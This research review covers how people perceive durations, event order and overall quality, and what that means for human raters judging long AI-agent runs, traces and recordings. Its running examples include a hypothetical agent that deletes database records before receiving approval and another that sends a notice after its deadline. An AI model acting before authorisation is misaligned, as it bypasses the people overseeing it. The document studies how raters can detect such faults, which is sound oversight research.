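People make a prospective judgment of duration when they know beforehand that they will have to estimate the time, and a retrospective judgment when they find out only after the interval ends. A rater who first learns from the form that timing counts judges only the first run retrospectively, because they expect the question on later runs.

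Block and Zakay (1997), in *Prospective and retrospective duration judgments*, reviewed 20 experiments that directly compared these two kinds of judgment. Prospective judgments, made by people who knew they would be asked about duration, were longer and varied less from person to person. They attribute the difference to attention and memory. People who expect the question attend to the passage of time, and the more they attend to it, the longer the interval seems. People who don't expect the question have to reconstruct the duration from what they remember.

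If this is right, a demanding task should have opposite effects on the two kinds of judgment. *How cognitive load affects duration judgments* (Block, Hancock and Zakay, 2010) found, across 117 experiments, that harder mental work shortened the duration estimates of people who expected to be asked for one and lengthened those of people who did not.

Experiments with longer intervals are rarer. Tobin, Bisson and Grondin (2010), in *An Ecological Approach to Prospective and Retrospective Timing of Long Durations*, interrupted 116 people at video gaming centres after 12, 35 or 58 minutes. Players who expected to be asked how long they had played gave estimates that averaged 1.375 times the real duration, compared with 1.115 times for those who did not. On average, players estimated the 12-minute session at 18 minutes. All the players had said they planned to play for at least three hours, and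 Tobin and colleagues suspect this pushed the estimates up.

The largest retrospective study had about 24,500 participants. Balcı, Ünübol and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of retrospective timing*, gave adults across Türkiye a booklet of questionnaires and then asked, without warning, how long it had taken them. People overestimated durations below about 15 minutes and underestimated longer ones. Ten minutes seemed nearly half as long again, while people who had taken 90 minutes lost about half an hour. The straight line that best fits the data is

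estimated minutes = 5.92 + 0.67 × actual minutes.

On that line, waits of 10 and 11 minutes correspond to estimates of 12.6 and 13.3 minutes, which differ by only about 40 seconds. Most people also rounded to a multiple of five, which would often remove the difference. At ten minutes, the standard deviation across people's estimates was about 55% of the mean. Participants worked at their own pace, so slow and fast finishers may have differed in other ways. However, the compression agrees with what Droit-Volet and colleagues found for long durations.

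The number of events in an interval also affects how long it seems. *The Return Trip Is Felt Shorter Only Postdictively* summarises one explanation, that people rebuild a past interval from the changes they remember, so more changes make it seem longer. If two agents each wait 40 minutes for a reply, one checking the inbox every minute and the other sleeping until the reply arrives, a rater who gets a surprise question about duration would probably remember the first wait as longer. The prediction is less clear for a rater who expects the question, because forty identical checks may hold the rater's attention or be so dull that the rater thinks about the time instead.

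Someone who reads a trace does not experience the wait. Forty inbox checks might take a minute to read, while a single line for the sleep takes a second. If the trace has no clock times, the reader can judge how long the wait was only from the amount of text.

### One score for the whole run

A rater who gives a long run a single score has to combine an hour or more of events from memory. Duration neglect is the tendency to give an episode's length little or no weight in such a judgment. The peak-end rule is the proposal that people instead use the most intense moment and the final one.

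In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 people pleasant and unpleasant film clips of different lengths. The viewers rated their feelings throughout each clip and then rated the clip overall. Length had only a small effect on the overall ratings, and the feelings reported during the clips fully accounted for that effect. In a second experiment, 96 people ranked the clips. Length affected the rankings less among those who ranked the clips from memory than among those who had known about the ranking in advance.

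In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Memory may not fully explain this choice, since people also tend to like sequences that improve.

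Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found a similar pattern in a hospital. In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, 154 people rated their pain every minute during colonoscopies that lasted 4 to 67 minutes. Their later ratings of the total pain reflected how much it hurt at the worst moment and in the last three minutes, and had almost no relation to how long the procedure took. *Memories of Colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes, which was uncomfortable but less painful. These patients rated the unpleasantness of the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 in the other group. The trial is the best evidence that the ending itself matters, though it also shows that the effect can be modest.

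Later work supports duration neglect more clearly than it supports the peak-end rule as an explanation. In a meta-analysis, *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?* (2022), Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.58 between overall evaluations and the peak and end, and a near-zero effect of duration. But the plain average of all the moments predicted the evaluations about as well. In *A Test of the Peak-End Rule with Extended Autobiographical Events* (2008), Kemp, Burt and Furneaux followed 49 students through a week's holiday. The peak and end were not especially good predictors of how happy the students remembered being. Their happiness during the most memorable or unusual 24 hours was a better predictor.

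These results predict that a rater who scores a long agent run once, at the end, will give little weight to a wait in the middle unless it becomes the most memorable part of the run. The rater will also penalize a fault near the end more than the same fault near the start. Run Y should therefore score lower than run Z, because Y's late notice is the agent's last act, whereas Z wastes most of 40 minutes early on and then finishes on time. However, that comparison is a poor test because Y also breaks a stated rule. A better test would put the same 40-minute wait early in one run and late in another, with equal total time and no deadline.

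The prediction also goes beyond the evidence, because participants in these studies judged their own pain or pleasure, whereas a rater judges someone else's work. *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (Hang, Ono and Yamada, 2021) is closer to the rater's situation. In that study, 136 people watched a video in which one robot shared its battery power with another, either at the beginning or at the end. Viewers then said how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give the robot that had received help. The average was 512 yen when the scene came last and 409 when it came first. The scene's position therefore seems to have affected viewers' responses, although the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039) and viewers were deciding on a gift to one robot, not rating the other's work.

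### Remembering which came first

A rater can notice both the deletion and the approval in run X and still forget which came first. Forgetting the order is more likely when an event boundary separates them. An event boundary is a point where the activity or setting changes, such as when an agent leaves the database and opens its email.

DuBrow and Davachi (2013), in *The Influence of Context Boundaries on Memory for the Sequential Order of Events*, showed people a series of pictures that switched between faces and objects. Later they presented two of the pictures and asked which had come first. People were less accurate if the series had switched category between the two. Horner, Bisby and colleagues (2016) found a similar effect with doorways in *The Role of Spatial Boundaries in Shaping Long-Term Event Representations*. People walked through a series of virtual rooms and remembered the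 order of two objects better when both had been in the same room.

This is a problem for raters of agent runs, since the deletion in run X happens in the database and the request for approval happens in a message to the manager. But Wen and Egner (2022) reversed the effect in *Retrieval Context Determines Whether Event Boundaries Impair or Enhance Temporal Order Memory*. Some participants saw each picture again with the context in which it had first appeared, such as a coloured frame, and they remembered order better across boundaries than within a single context. Someone who recalls that the database work came before the email can infer that an action in the database came before one in the email. A display that labels each step with its subtask should therefore help.

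Expectations cause a different kind of error. In *Scripts in Memory for Text* (1979), Bower, Black and Turner had people read about routine activities with some of the actions out of their usual order. When they recalled the texts, they tended to put those actions back in their usual place. A rater who knows that approval usually comes before deletion could make the same mistake and remember run X as correct.

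### When the presentation changes the verdict

Playback speed can also change how intentional an agent's actions seem. Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016), in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, showed people surveillance footage of a fatal shooting or broadcast replays of violent tackles in American football. Across four experiments with 1,610 people, those who saw the action in slow motion were more likely to think it was intentional. One reason was that the person seemed to have had more time to act, even when viewers knew how much time had passed. In four more experiments, seeing the footage at both regular speed and in slow motion reduced the bias but did not remove it.

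Recordings of agents are more likely to be sped up than slowed down, because long waits, such as one of 40 minutes, are tedious to watch. Caruso and colleagues did not test sped-up video. If it has the opposite effect to slow motion, an agent that spent 16 seconds checking a record will look careless when the recording plays at eight times normal speed and the check lasts two seconds. An on-screen clock may not fully correct that impression, just as knowing the real duration did not correct the impression of intent.

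Timing can change how people judge a robot even when its path stays the same. Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018), in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, filmed a robot arm carrying a cup and varied only when it reached each point. They first showed 61 people a selection of 20 timings and asked open questions to learn which qualities they mentioned unprompted. Another 40 people then rated four versions, slow or fast and with or without a pause. The pause made the robot seem less competent and less confident, and its motion less natural. Higher speed made the robot seem more confident and the cup seem lighter, but had little effect on perceived competence.

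The pause had these effects even though it did not lengthen the movement as a whole. Zhou and colleagues explain this with a model in which viewers expect the robot to keep

k × T + 1/τ

as low as possible. T is the total duration, τ is how certain the robot is about its surroundings by the end, and k sets how much it values speed. The robot learns most when it is still, so a pause suggests that it began with little certainty. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the average ratings. That covers only eight timings, and Zhou and colleagues had tuned the model to the same ratings, but similar tuning on random data reached only 0.3 on average.

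People sometimes see a machine's pause favorably. Tan and colleagues' participants often took a slow answer from a language model as a sign of thought. In a robot study by Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025), *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, the arm seemed more intelligent when it stopped for longer before lifting a game piece. Viewers seem to look for a reason for a pause, and a stop before a decision is easier to explain than one while the arm is moving across a table.

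Tashiro and colleagues also compared a live robot with a recording. Ten people watched the arm move a piece with seven different timings, and also judged the motions on video. Live, timing affected how intelligent and lifelike the arm seemed. On video, timing had no significant effect on those general impressions, though it did affect some narrower ones. For example, a faster withdrawal still made the robot seem more eager for its opponent to take the piece.

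This is weak evidence that video reduces the effects of timing. Six comparisons on seven measures make 42 tests in each condition, so chance alone would produce about two results below p = 0.05 and about four below p = 0.1. Tashiro and colleagues report two and five such results for the live robot, and one and three for video. They did not test whether the live and video effects differed. People may well miss some things on video that they notice in person, but showing this would require a much larger study.

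### What to put on the screen

Raters should not have to estimate durations that the software has already recorded. The display should show the clock time of each step, and the length of each wait and what it followed, such as "40 minutes since the backup finished". It should also show the deadline, because a rater who has forgotten that the notice was due at 17:00 won't recognize that 17:06 is late.

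A bar can show elapsed time as length, and people compare lengths far more easily than remembered waits. Both runs in a pair need the same scale, or a 10-minute wait in a short run will look longer than a 20-minute wait in a long one. On a scale that fits a whole afternoon, an action of a few seconds will be almost invisible, so the bar should supplement the printed times. The bar and the list of steps should stay visible while the rater answers, so that the rater can look up the order of approval and deletion rather than recall it.

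Recordings should play the agent's actions at true speed. If a wait is too long to watch, it is better to cut it and show how much time is missing than to fast-forward, which also distorts the actions on either side. Raters who slow down a passage should also see it at normal speed, though Caruso and colleagues' results suggest that some bias will remain.

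## Comparing and marking long video recordings

A software log can record the second an agent sent a message, but people have to mark when it began the job of asking for approval, or when they felt it had waited too long. Researchers who build video datasets have long asked people to mark when actions start and end, and have measured how much their marks differ. Most of the clips last between a few seconds and a few minutes, so the results are only a rough guide to recordings of an hour or more.

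### Where an action starts and ends

The usual measure of agreement is temporal overlap, the time that both annotators marked divided by the time that at least one of them marked. If one annotator marks an action from second 10 to second 20 and another from second 12 to second 22, they share 8 seconds out of 12, an overlap of 0.67.

In *What Actions are Needed for Understanding Human Actions in Videos?*, Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and Gupta (2017) had workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk mark actions that earlier annotators had marked. The average overlap with the earlier marks was 72.5% in Charades, a set of household videos that last about 30 seconds, and 58.7% in a set of sports videos. In Charades, the median difference was 0.9 seconds for the start of an action and 1.4 seconds for the end.

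Differences of that size matter mainly for short actions. If the second annotator starts 0.9 seconds late and stops 1.4 seconds early, the overlap is 0.54 for a five-second action and 0.96 for a one-minute action. Annotators did agree more on longer activities. But unclear boundaries explain only part of the disagreement. When Sigurdsson and colleagues ignored a zone around each boundary that extended a third of the action's length in both directions, the overlap rose only to 79.8%, so some annotators must have marked a substantially different stretch of the video.

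Annotators can also follow different conventions for where an action starts and ends. *Towards Agentic Video Corpus Moment Retrieval* (2026) compares old and revised boundaries for 872 Charades descriptions whose wording had not changed. Only 36.1% of the old intervals overlapped the revised ones by at least half. Adding a margin around a model's predicted intervals raised the share that matched the old boundaries from 26.4% to 74.5%, but hardly changed the share that matched the revised ones. Apparently, the original annotators had left some room around each action and the revisers had not.

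*Trespassing the Boundaries* (Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues, 2017) found similar differences in three sets of video from head-mounted cameras. In one set, "pour" includes picking up the container and putting it down, while in another, an example starts when there is already oil in the pan. Even within one set, "cut pepper" covers both cutting a single slice in 3 seconds and cutting a whole pepper in 80.

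Rubicon Boundaries is a definition of where an action starts and ends, meant to make annotators more consistent. It borrows from a psychological model that divides an action into preparation and execution. The annotator starts the interval at the last preparatory movement, such as reaching for a fridge handle, and ends it when the person achieves the goal, such as opening the door. Annotators who knew only the name of the action had an average overlap of 0.63. A different group that used the definition averaged 0.83, and the standard deviation fell from 0.22 to 0.11.

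The improvement depended on who did the marking. University students applied the definition without help, but when Moltisanti and colleagues tested two actions on Mechanical Turk, agreement improved only slightly. Just a quarter of the workers correctly answered two questions that checked whether they understood the phases, perhaps because they rushed or because the definition was too hard. A project that relies on such a definition should test raters on it before they start marking.

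The same approach would work for an agent. "Asks for approval" could begin when the agent opens a draft to the manager and end when it sends the message. A deadline should apply to the end of the action, because an agent that opens the staff notice at 16:58 and sends it at 17:03 is late.

A definition of start and end still leaves open how finely to divide the activity. In *Generic Event Boundary Detection*, Shou, Lei and colleagues (2021) had people divide clips of about ten seconds into events without a list of actions to look for. People were told to go one level below the main event, so a long jump would become a run, a jump and a landing, but not individual footsteps. Five people marked each clip. The agreement score, where 1 is a perfect match, penalised both missing and extra marks and was averaged over timing tolerances from 0.2 to 1 second. Most clips scored above 0.5. Shou and colleagues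 kept the different versions because they considered more than one level of detail legitimate.

Practice can bring raters closer to the same level. In *Knowledge-based intervention improves older adult recognition memory for novel activity*, participants repeated a practice video until they marked at least three events. They did not know three was the minimum, so they could not aim for it.

Small errors in marking a boundary matter when a score depends on its exact position. *AskStream* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model watching a video asks and answers questions at the right time. Annotators mark a time window for each action. A correct action earns no credit before the window opens, full credit at the opening, and steadily less after that. If an annotator marks the opening a second late, a model that acts at the true opening gets zero instead of full credit. A short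 grace period before the window would prevent this.

### Putting clips in order

In *Can you SPLICE it together?*, Ballout, Wilfred and colleagues (2025) measured how well people can recover the order of events from their content. Their SPLICE benchmark consists of 3,381 instructional videos on tasks such as changing a tyre or a printer cartridge. They cut each video at its main steps into two to seven clips, showed viewers the clips in random order, and asked them to put the clips back in order.

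People got the whole sequence right for 84.86% of videos, compared with 21.14% for random guessing. But they did much worse with more clips.

| Clips per video | Videos | Whole order correct | Implied accuracy per neighbouring pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 3,113 | about 88% | 94% |
| 6 | 172 | 55% | 89% |
| 7 | 96 | 41% | 86% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a longer sequence offers more chances for a mistake and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. To adjust roughly for this, the last column shows a viewer's estimated chance of getting each neighbouring pair right, assuming that the chance is the same for every pair and independent of the others. That chance also falls, so the longer sequences were harder in other ways too. Repetition is one likely reason. Ballout and colleagues note that videos with many steps often show the same action several times, such as prolonged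 mixing, and they excluded videos with more than seven clips partly for that reason. Long agent runs are often repetitive too, for example when the agent keeps checking an inbox.

These figures may still overstate human ability. The four annotators all co-wrote the paper, and they removed 219 of the original 3,600 videos because the order was impossible to determine. Familiarity with the task helped, with people ordering 85% of everyday tasks correctly and 80% of technical ones. Short captions made no real difference.

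SPLICE also tests a different skill from judging an agent's run. A person who reassembles clips works out which order makes sense, whereas a rater has to notice the order that actually occurred. In run X, the deletion came before the approval, but someone given shuffled clips of the two would probably put the approval first, because that is how the job should go. If clips from a run appear separately, each therefore needs its clock time and position in the sequence.

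A simpler test is to show people two segments and ask which came first. According to Moltisanti and colleagues, Zhou and Berg (2015) ran such a test with first-person video. People's accuracy rose with segment length up to 60 frames, then levelled off. Sixty frames is only a few seconds of video, so the result is weak evidence about how well people can order events half an hour apart.

### Marking moments while the video plays

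In some studies, people press a key or move a slider while the video plays, without pausing it. This is quick, and it records what viewers think before they know the ending. But every mark comes late, because the viewer has to notice the event, decide that it matters and then respond.

In *The Hippocampal Film Editor*, 16 people watched films and pressed a key whenever they felt that one event had ended and another had begun. The researchers subtracted 0.9 seconds from the time of every press, a delay they had estimated in earlier reaction-time tests. A project could make its own estimate with a practice recording in which the events to be marked happen at known times. If a rater's presses come a median of 1.2 seconds after those events, the project would subtract 1.2 seconds from that rater's later marks.

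Estimating lag for a slider takes a different method, because a continuous rating has no single press to time. One option is to have a few people rate the same recording carefully, with pauses, then shift the live ratings back in small steps until they correlate best with the careful ones. The size of that shift is the estimated lag. This works best when the ratings change sharply. If a rater's approval sinks slowly over a 40-minute wait, many shifts will fit about equally well, though an error of a second or two hardly matters there.

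The lag affects some timing judgments more than others. Suppose a rater responds L seconds late to two events at times t₁ and t₂. The measured gap between them is

(t₂ + L) − (t₁ + L) = t₂ − t₁,

so the lag cancels out of a delay if it is the same both times. It does not cancel out of a deadline. With a lag of 0.9 seconds, a rater would mark a notice sent at 16:59:59.6 as arriving at 17:00:00.5, and a punctual notice would look late. Nor is the lag always constant, because people may respond faster to an event they expect than to one that surprises them. If two events are less than a second or so apart, live marks cannot reliably show which came first.

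Researchers also have to combine marks from different viewers. *The Hippocampal Film Editor* treats marks from different people within about two seconds of each other as one boundary, placed at their average time. That made sense for a study whose brain scanner took one image about every two seconds. In an agent recording, the same rule could merge a deletion with an approval that followed a second later, hiding the fact that the agent acted before it had approval. Raters should therefore label each mark with the event it refers to.

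A single viewer marking boundaries live will also miss some. *Aging alters neural activity at event boundaries in the hippocampus* used 12 film boundaries on which earlier viewers had agreed most. In new groups of only 14 viewers each, young viewers marked these boundaries 82% of the time and older viewers 86%, so viewers missed even obvious boundaries roughly one time in six.

Viewers agree most when the change is abrupt. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* reports that 98% of viewers marked a film's jump from a television studio to a rainy night in Marseille. An agent that switches from a database to an email program creates a similarly clear break. No visible change shows when a wait has become too long, so live marks of that moment will probably vary much more.

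### How people compare two robot videos

Marking a moment is a narrower task than deciding which of two recordings is better. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied such comparisons using videos of a robot arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin. They had 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos, then played each person a recording of their screen and asked what they had been thinking.

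Every participant put either safety or efficiency first, but they had trouble settling on criteria. One initially treated knocking over a can as a serious fault because the robot might be unable to pick it up, then changed priorities partway through after seeing the robot do so successfully. Others could not tell whether a movement was unusually long because they did not know the normal range. Participants also missed details, such as a light collision. Some lost concentration, and one participant called the work "incredibly tedious".

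Lyu and colleagues redesigned the interface to address these difficulties. It starts with pairs of videos that differ clearly, so that raters see the range of behaviour early. Raters can use buttons to replay key moments, such as a collision or the release of the can, and if both videos contain the moment, the two clips play together. A chart shows how an unusual feature of a video compares with the rest of the collection. The system also occasionally repeats an earlier pair, then shows praise if the rater gives the same answer and suggests a break if not.

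One group of 21 people used this version, and another 21 used a plain interface. Each person judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. People gave the same answer to 79% of the repeats with the plain interface and 89% with the new one. The new interface also took longer, with the average time per person rising from 1,350 to 1,877 seconds, or from about 12 to 16 seconds per pair.

The higher consistency does not show that the answers were better, because a rater can be consistent by always following the highlighted feature, even if it matters little. The new interface also changed several things at once, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. For example, the messages after repeated pairs may have been enough to make people more careful.

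In the interviews, six of the 21 people with the plain interface said they had overlooked how long the robot took, seven said they had overlooked its speed, and none said they had overlooked collisions. The clips lasted at most eight seconds and played side by side, so over a quarter of these raters overlooked duration even when it was easy to compare. People with the plain interface were also about as confident in their labels as the other group.

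For runs W and Z, a similar interface could offer a button for the moment the backup finished and a chart showing that 40 minutes is an unusually long wait. These features would help raters judge the delay, but would also draw their attention to it. A study of whether people notice delays unprompted should first use an interface without these features.

### Side by side or one after the other

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) argues for showing raters the two videos they are comparing at the same time. If raters watch one after the other, the first can become the standard for judging the second, and the peak-end rule may distort how they remember each video. Bewley and Lecue therefore looped short videos side by side with no time limit, hoping to reduce the memory distortion at least partly. They did not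 test whether this works better than consecutive playback.

The argument is convincing for clips of a few seconds, which a rater can replay until nothing depends on memory. It is weaker for hour-long recordings, because a person cannot follow two screens of text at once and will miss events on one while reading the other.

Side-by-side playback also requires choosing how to align the videos. If runs W and Z are aligned by clock time, both agents ask for approval at 16:32 and seem equally prompt. If they are aligned at the end of the backup, the agent in W asks after two minutes, while the agent in Z does nothing for another 38 minutes. Aligning at the end of the backup works for judging the delay, but judging whether an agent met a deadline requires clock time. A rater who has to judge both should see both alignments.

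For long runs, a reasonable compromise is to play recordings W and Z one after the other and then show matching moments side by side. Half the raters should see W first, and the other half should see Z first.

### Choosing a procedure

The table gives rough estimates of one rater's time for a pair of one-hour recordings. They leave out training, breaks and preparation of the material. The estimate for free marking assumes about a minute per mark, because Shou and colleagues' annotators took around five minutes to place five or six boundaries in a clip.

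| Procedure | Rater time per pair |
|---|---|
| Watch both recordings once | 2 hours |
| Watch both recordings twice | 4 hours |
| Watch once and freely mark five moments in each | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Watch once, then review five 30-second clips from each | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Watch only the ten clips, with preset times | 5 minutes |

In 100 hours, raters could judge 1,200 pairs from clips but only 50 from whole recordings. However, whoever selects the clips has already decided where the faults might be. A clip also cannot show a 40-minute wait, so the display has to include the length of the wait. Clips work well for checking a known constraint, such as approval before deletion, but whole recordings are better for finding unexpected faults.

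Preset boundaries save time but influence the people who check them. In *Event-STVG* (2026), reviewers of football videos could see the original interval while they set their own. The average overlap was 89.74% and the median was 100%, so reviewers left at least half of the intervals unchanged. The originals may have been right, but the reviewers may have accepted them too readily, and the paper does not treat the result as independent agreement. Some raters should therefore mark a sample without seeing the preset times.

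Free marking usually needs several people. *HD-EPIC* (2025), a set of kitchen videos, had at least three annotators per action and added more if they disagreed too much. It then kept the marks from the annotator who agreed best with the others, or merged those from the best two. This selection is sensible for finding when someone opened a drawer, but it would be a mistake for acceptable windows, where the spread between raters is part of the result.

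A second viewing is worthwhile only if it answers a different question. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), annotators found 76.7% of what they should have found in a 30-second video when they answered up to 52 questions together, compared with 66.7% when they answered one at a time. Combining the questions also cut the time from 7.1 minutes to 3.8. However, a list that mentions lateness will make raters look for it. To learn whether raters notice timing unprompted, a project can ask for an overall verdict after the first viewing and then ask the timing questions alongside the clips. This adds about five minutes, whereas watching both recordings again would take two hours.

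## Marking steps in long agent traces

Software has already divided a text trace into numbered steps, so raters only have to choose a step, and their answers need no correction for reaction lag. Most evidence on how consistently people choose comes from failed runs, in which raters look for the step that caused the failure. Agreement coefficients reach 0.91 on that task, but the coefficient was 0.05 when raters marked the steps at which someone should have interrupted an agent.

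### Finding the step that caused a failure

Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had people find the earliest decisive error in each of 486 failed runs. An error is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, assuming the earlier steps stayed the same and the later steps were done properly. If the manager in run X had refused, the decisive error would be the deletion at 16:32.

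Three people from a trained pool of 20 labelled each run. Agreement between labellers (kappa) was 0.91 on 400 customer-service runs, averaging 29 steps, from the tau-squared benchmark. It was 0.67 on 86 runs, averaging 120 steps, from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks.

For each run, these raters received the full task specification, details of the failure, and a step proposed by each of three language models that had already read the same material. For a customer-service run, the failure details included the database conditions that the agent had not met, which must often have narrowed the search to a few actions.

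The 0.67 also excludes the hardest cases. Three raters labelled each of 110 programming runs, and Qi and colleagues dropped the 24 in which no two raters chose the same step. At least two raters agreed on each of the other 86 runs, and 66.7% of rater pairs matched, so all three agreed on about half of those runs. With the 24 dropped runs included, 52% of pairs match, and all three raters agree on only about 43 of 110 runs. Two people choosing at random from 120 steps would hardly ever match, so kappa is nearly the same as the share of matching pairs and would be about 0.52 for all 110 runs.

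*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave raters a procedure for tracing a failed programming run back to its cause. The rater starts from the failed test, finds the step that produced the error, and asks which earlier decision led to that step. The rater repeats the question until the earlier steps contain no error or the cause lies outside the agent's decisions. For example, if the agent misread a search result and so edited the wrong file, leaving out a function the test needed, the rater would mark the misreading.

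Runs averaged 20 to 44 steps, depending on the software that ran the agent. A second person labelled a random 15% of them, and agreement (kappa) was 0.73. The raters were the paper's authors, who had the reference solution and could enter the agent's environment to check unclear cases. Each rater was assigned all 15 runs of a task and so came to know it well. Outside raters who see each task once would probably agree less.

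Two other projects found similar levels of agreement. In *TrajAudit* (2026), two raters looked for the earliest decisive error in programming runs and had a kappa of 0.78. They also wrote a correction for each marked step, and the agent resumed the run from there. If the run then succeeded, that is good evidence that the step contributed to the failure, though other steps may have too. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers examined failed runs by teams of agents. Before discussing their answers, they had an alpha of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step.

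Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, come closest to measuring what people can do with long traces without suggested answers. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science labelled failed runs that averaged 156 steps, typically taking 30 to 40 minutes per run. They had the task, the whole log and the official verdict. They also had summaries of each part of the log to help them navigate it, written by a language model that was instructed not to judge the cause of the failure.

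At least two students labelled each of 294 runs, which gives 310 pairs of answers. The two students chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs. The median gap was 5 steps, and in a quarter of the pairs the answers were at least 46 steps apart.

Near misses explain little of this disagreement. Only 10% of pairs differed by one to five steps, while 38% differed by more than 20. The runs came from teams of agents, and students also named the agent responsible. The median gap was 0 steps when both students blamed the same agent and 42 when they blamed different agents. Students who shared an explanation of the failure usually marked the same step or one near it, so most large gaps reflect different explanations.

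Some near misses come from how the log divides the agent's work into steps. In one run, an agent planning a trip on a $1,200 budget misread nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. At the correct prices, flights and lodging alone came to $1,230. The agent made this mistake for five properties in a single output, which the log records as steps 73 to 77. The official label is step 73, but the property the agent eventually chose is in step 74, so a rater could reasonably mark step 74 and be scored as wrong.

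Annotators can agree closely and still mark the wrong step. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a software engineer labelled 40 traces without knowing which had failed. The engineer avoided flagging successful runs, but usually marked steps where the agent's chance of success had already fallen or was not changing. Language models made the same kind of error. Agreement between people and models could therefore reflect a shared tendency to mark failures too late.

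### Marking when the agent notices

A rater who marks both an error and the agent's recognition of it also measures a delay. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, did this with 619 failed runs by agents that operate a computer through its screen. Ten graduate students marked the root-cause step, which is the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which the task could still have succeeded. They also marked the step at which the agent first explicitly recognised its failure. The delay is

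h = t_e − t_r,

where t_r is the root-cause step and t_e is the recognition step.

In one run, the agent had to find a wage on the most recent tax return. At action 24 it opened the 2023 return, although the 2024 one was listed on the same page, and it never went back. The root-cause step is 24, but there is no recognition step, so the delay is undefined.

These delays can be long. Mistakes such as misread screens and flawed plans stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step. Hu and colleagues also restarted agents immediately after an error and used a language model to judge when they noticed it. Those that noticed took 9 to 42 steps on average, depending on the model. Most agents in the wider set of restarts never noticed, so it is better to report their share beside the average, which leaves them out and makes agents look quicker to notice errors than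 they are.

Hu and colleagues report kappas of 0.77 to 0.88 where they describe how raters found the root cause. But according to their appendix, those figures measure agreement on whether the agent completed the whole task. They report no agreement figures for either marked step.

The delay between the root cause and its recognition may be less reliable than either mark. Raters judge the two steps separately, so the errors do not cancel as a constant reaction lag would. If the errors are independent, the variance of the delay is the sum of their variances. Recognition is probably easier to mark, since the rater looks for an explicit statement. But if two raters agree on the recognition step and place the root cause 46 steps apart, their delays still differ by 46 steps.

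### Marking when to interrupt

*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) examined whether software could identify when to interrupt an agent, using human judgments for comparison. Three trained raters independently read a 56-step trace of an agent fixing a bug in an astronomy program. At each step, they could recommend that the agent pause, reflect on alternatives or clarify what it was confused about. Their rubric defined each type of interruption in a line or two and stated that interruptions should be the exception.

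Rater A flagged 8 steps, B flagged 6 and C flagged 15, but no single step was flagged by all three. The raters agreed little on whether a step needed any interruption (alpha 0.047). They also agreed little on the type of interruption, with an alpha of 0.226 for "reflect" and −0.106 for "clarify". A negative alpha means less agreement than chance would produce.

| Pair of raters | Steps both flagged | Expected by chance | Kappa |
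|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| A and C | 3 | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| B and C | 0 | 1.6 | −0.18 |

The absence of a three-way match rules out strong agreement among the raters, but it doesn't distinguish weak agreement from none. Raters who placed 8, 6 and 15 flags at random would produce a three-way match in only about a fifth of traces.

A and B had some agreement, and most of the conflict involved C, who recommended clarification 13 times. Each kappa is very uncertain because there were so few flags. Treating the steps as independent gives a rough 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.77 for A and B's kappa.

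The study also warrants caution because it has a single author and one labelled trace. One rater initially recommended clarification at 53 of the 56 steps, apparently because they thought the task was to classify each step. Modgil discarded those answers and had the rater start again with clearer instructions. A later erratum corrects two errors in the explanation of how the software behaved. That software simulates frustration and other emotions, but the raters did not use it, so the erratum does not affect the agreement results.

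The scoring also required raters to flag exactly the same step. The only steps that A and B both flagged were 33, 42 and 44, in a stretch where the agent was visibly struggling. If one rater would interrupt at step 42 and another at step 43, they nearly agree, but kappa counts two disagreements. Agreement might have been higher if raters had marked acceptable windows, as in PITCH, where people's windows overlapped far more often than their best turns matched.

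### Why the results differ

The table includes a smaller study by Qi and colleagues, in which three students marked every error in 50 failed runs instead of choosing the decisive one.

| Study | What raters marked | Average steps | Raters and help | Agreement on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | One decisive error | 29 | Three per run, with failure details and three suggested steps | 0.91 |
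| *TrajAudit* | One decisive error | 52 | Two | 0.78 |
| Li and colleagues | Earliest decision behind the failure | 20 to 44 | Authors, with the reference solution | 0.73 |
| Qi and colleagues, programming | One decisive error | 120 | Three per run, with failure details and three suggested steps | 0.67, or about 0.52 with the dropped runs |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | One decisive step | Not reported | Three experienced developers | 0.64 |
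| Qi and colleagues, smaller study | Every error | 27 | Three students | 0.54 |
| Zhang and colleagues | One decisive error | 156 | Graduate students, with neutral summaries | 40% of pairs matched |
| Modgil | Every step that needed an interruption | 56 | Three, with a short rubric | 0.05 |

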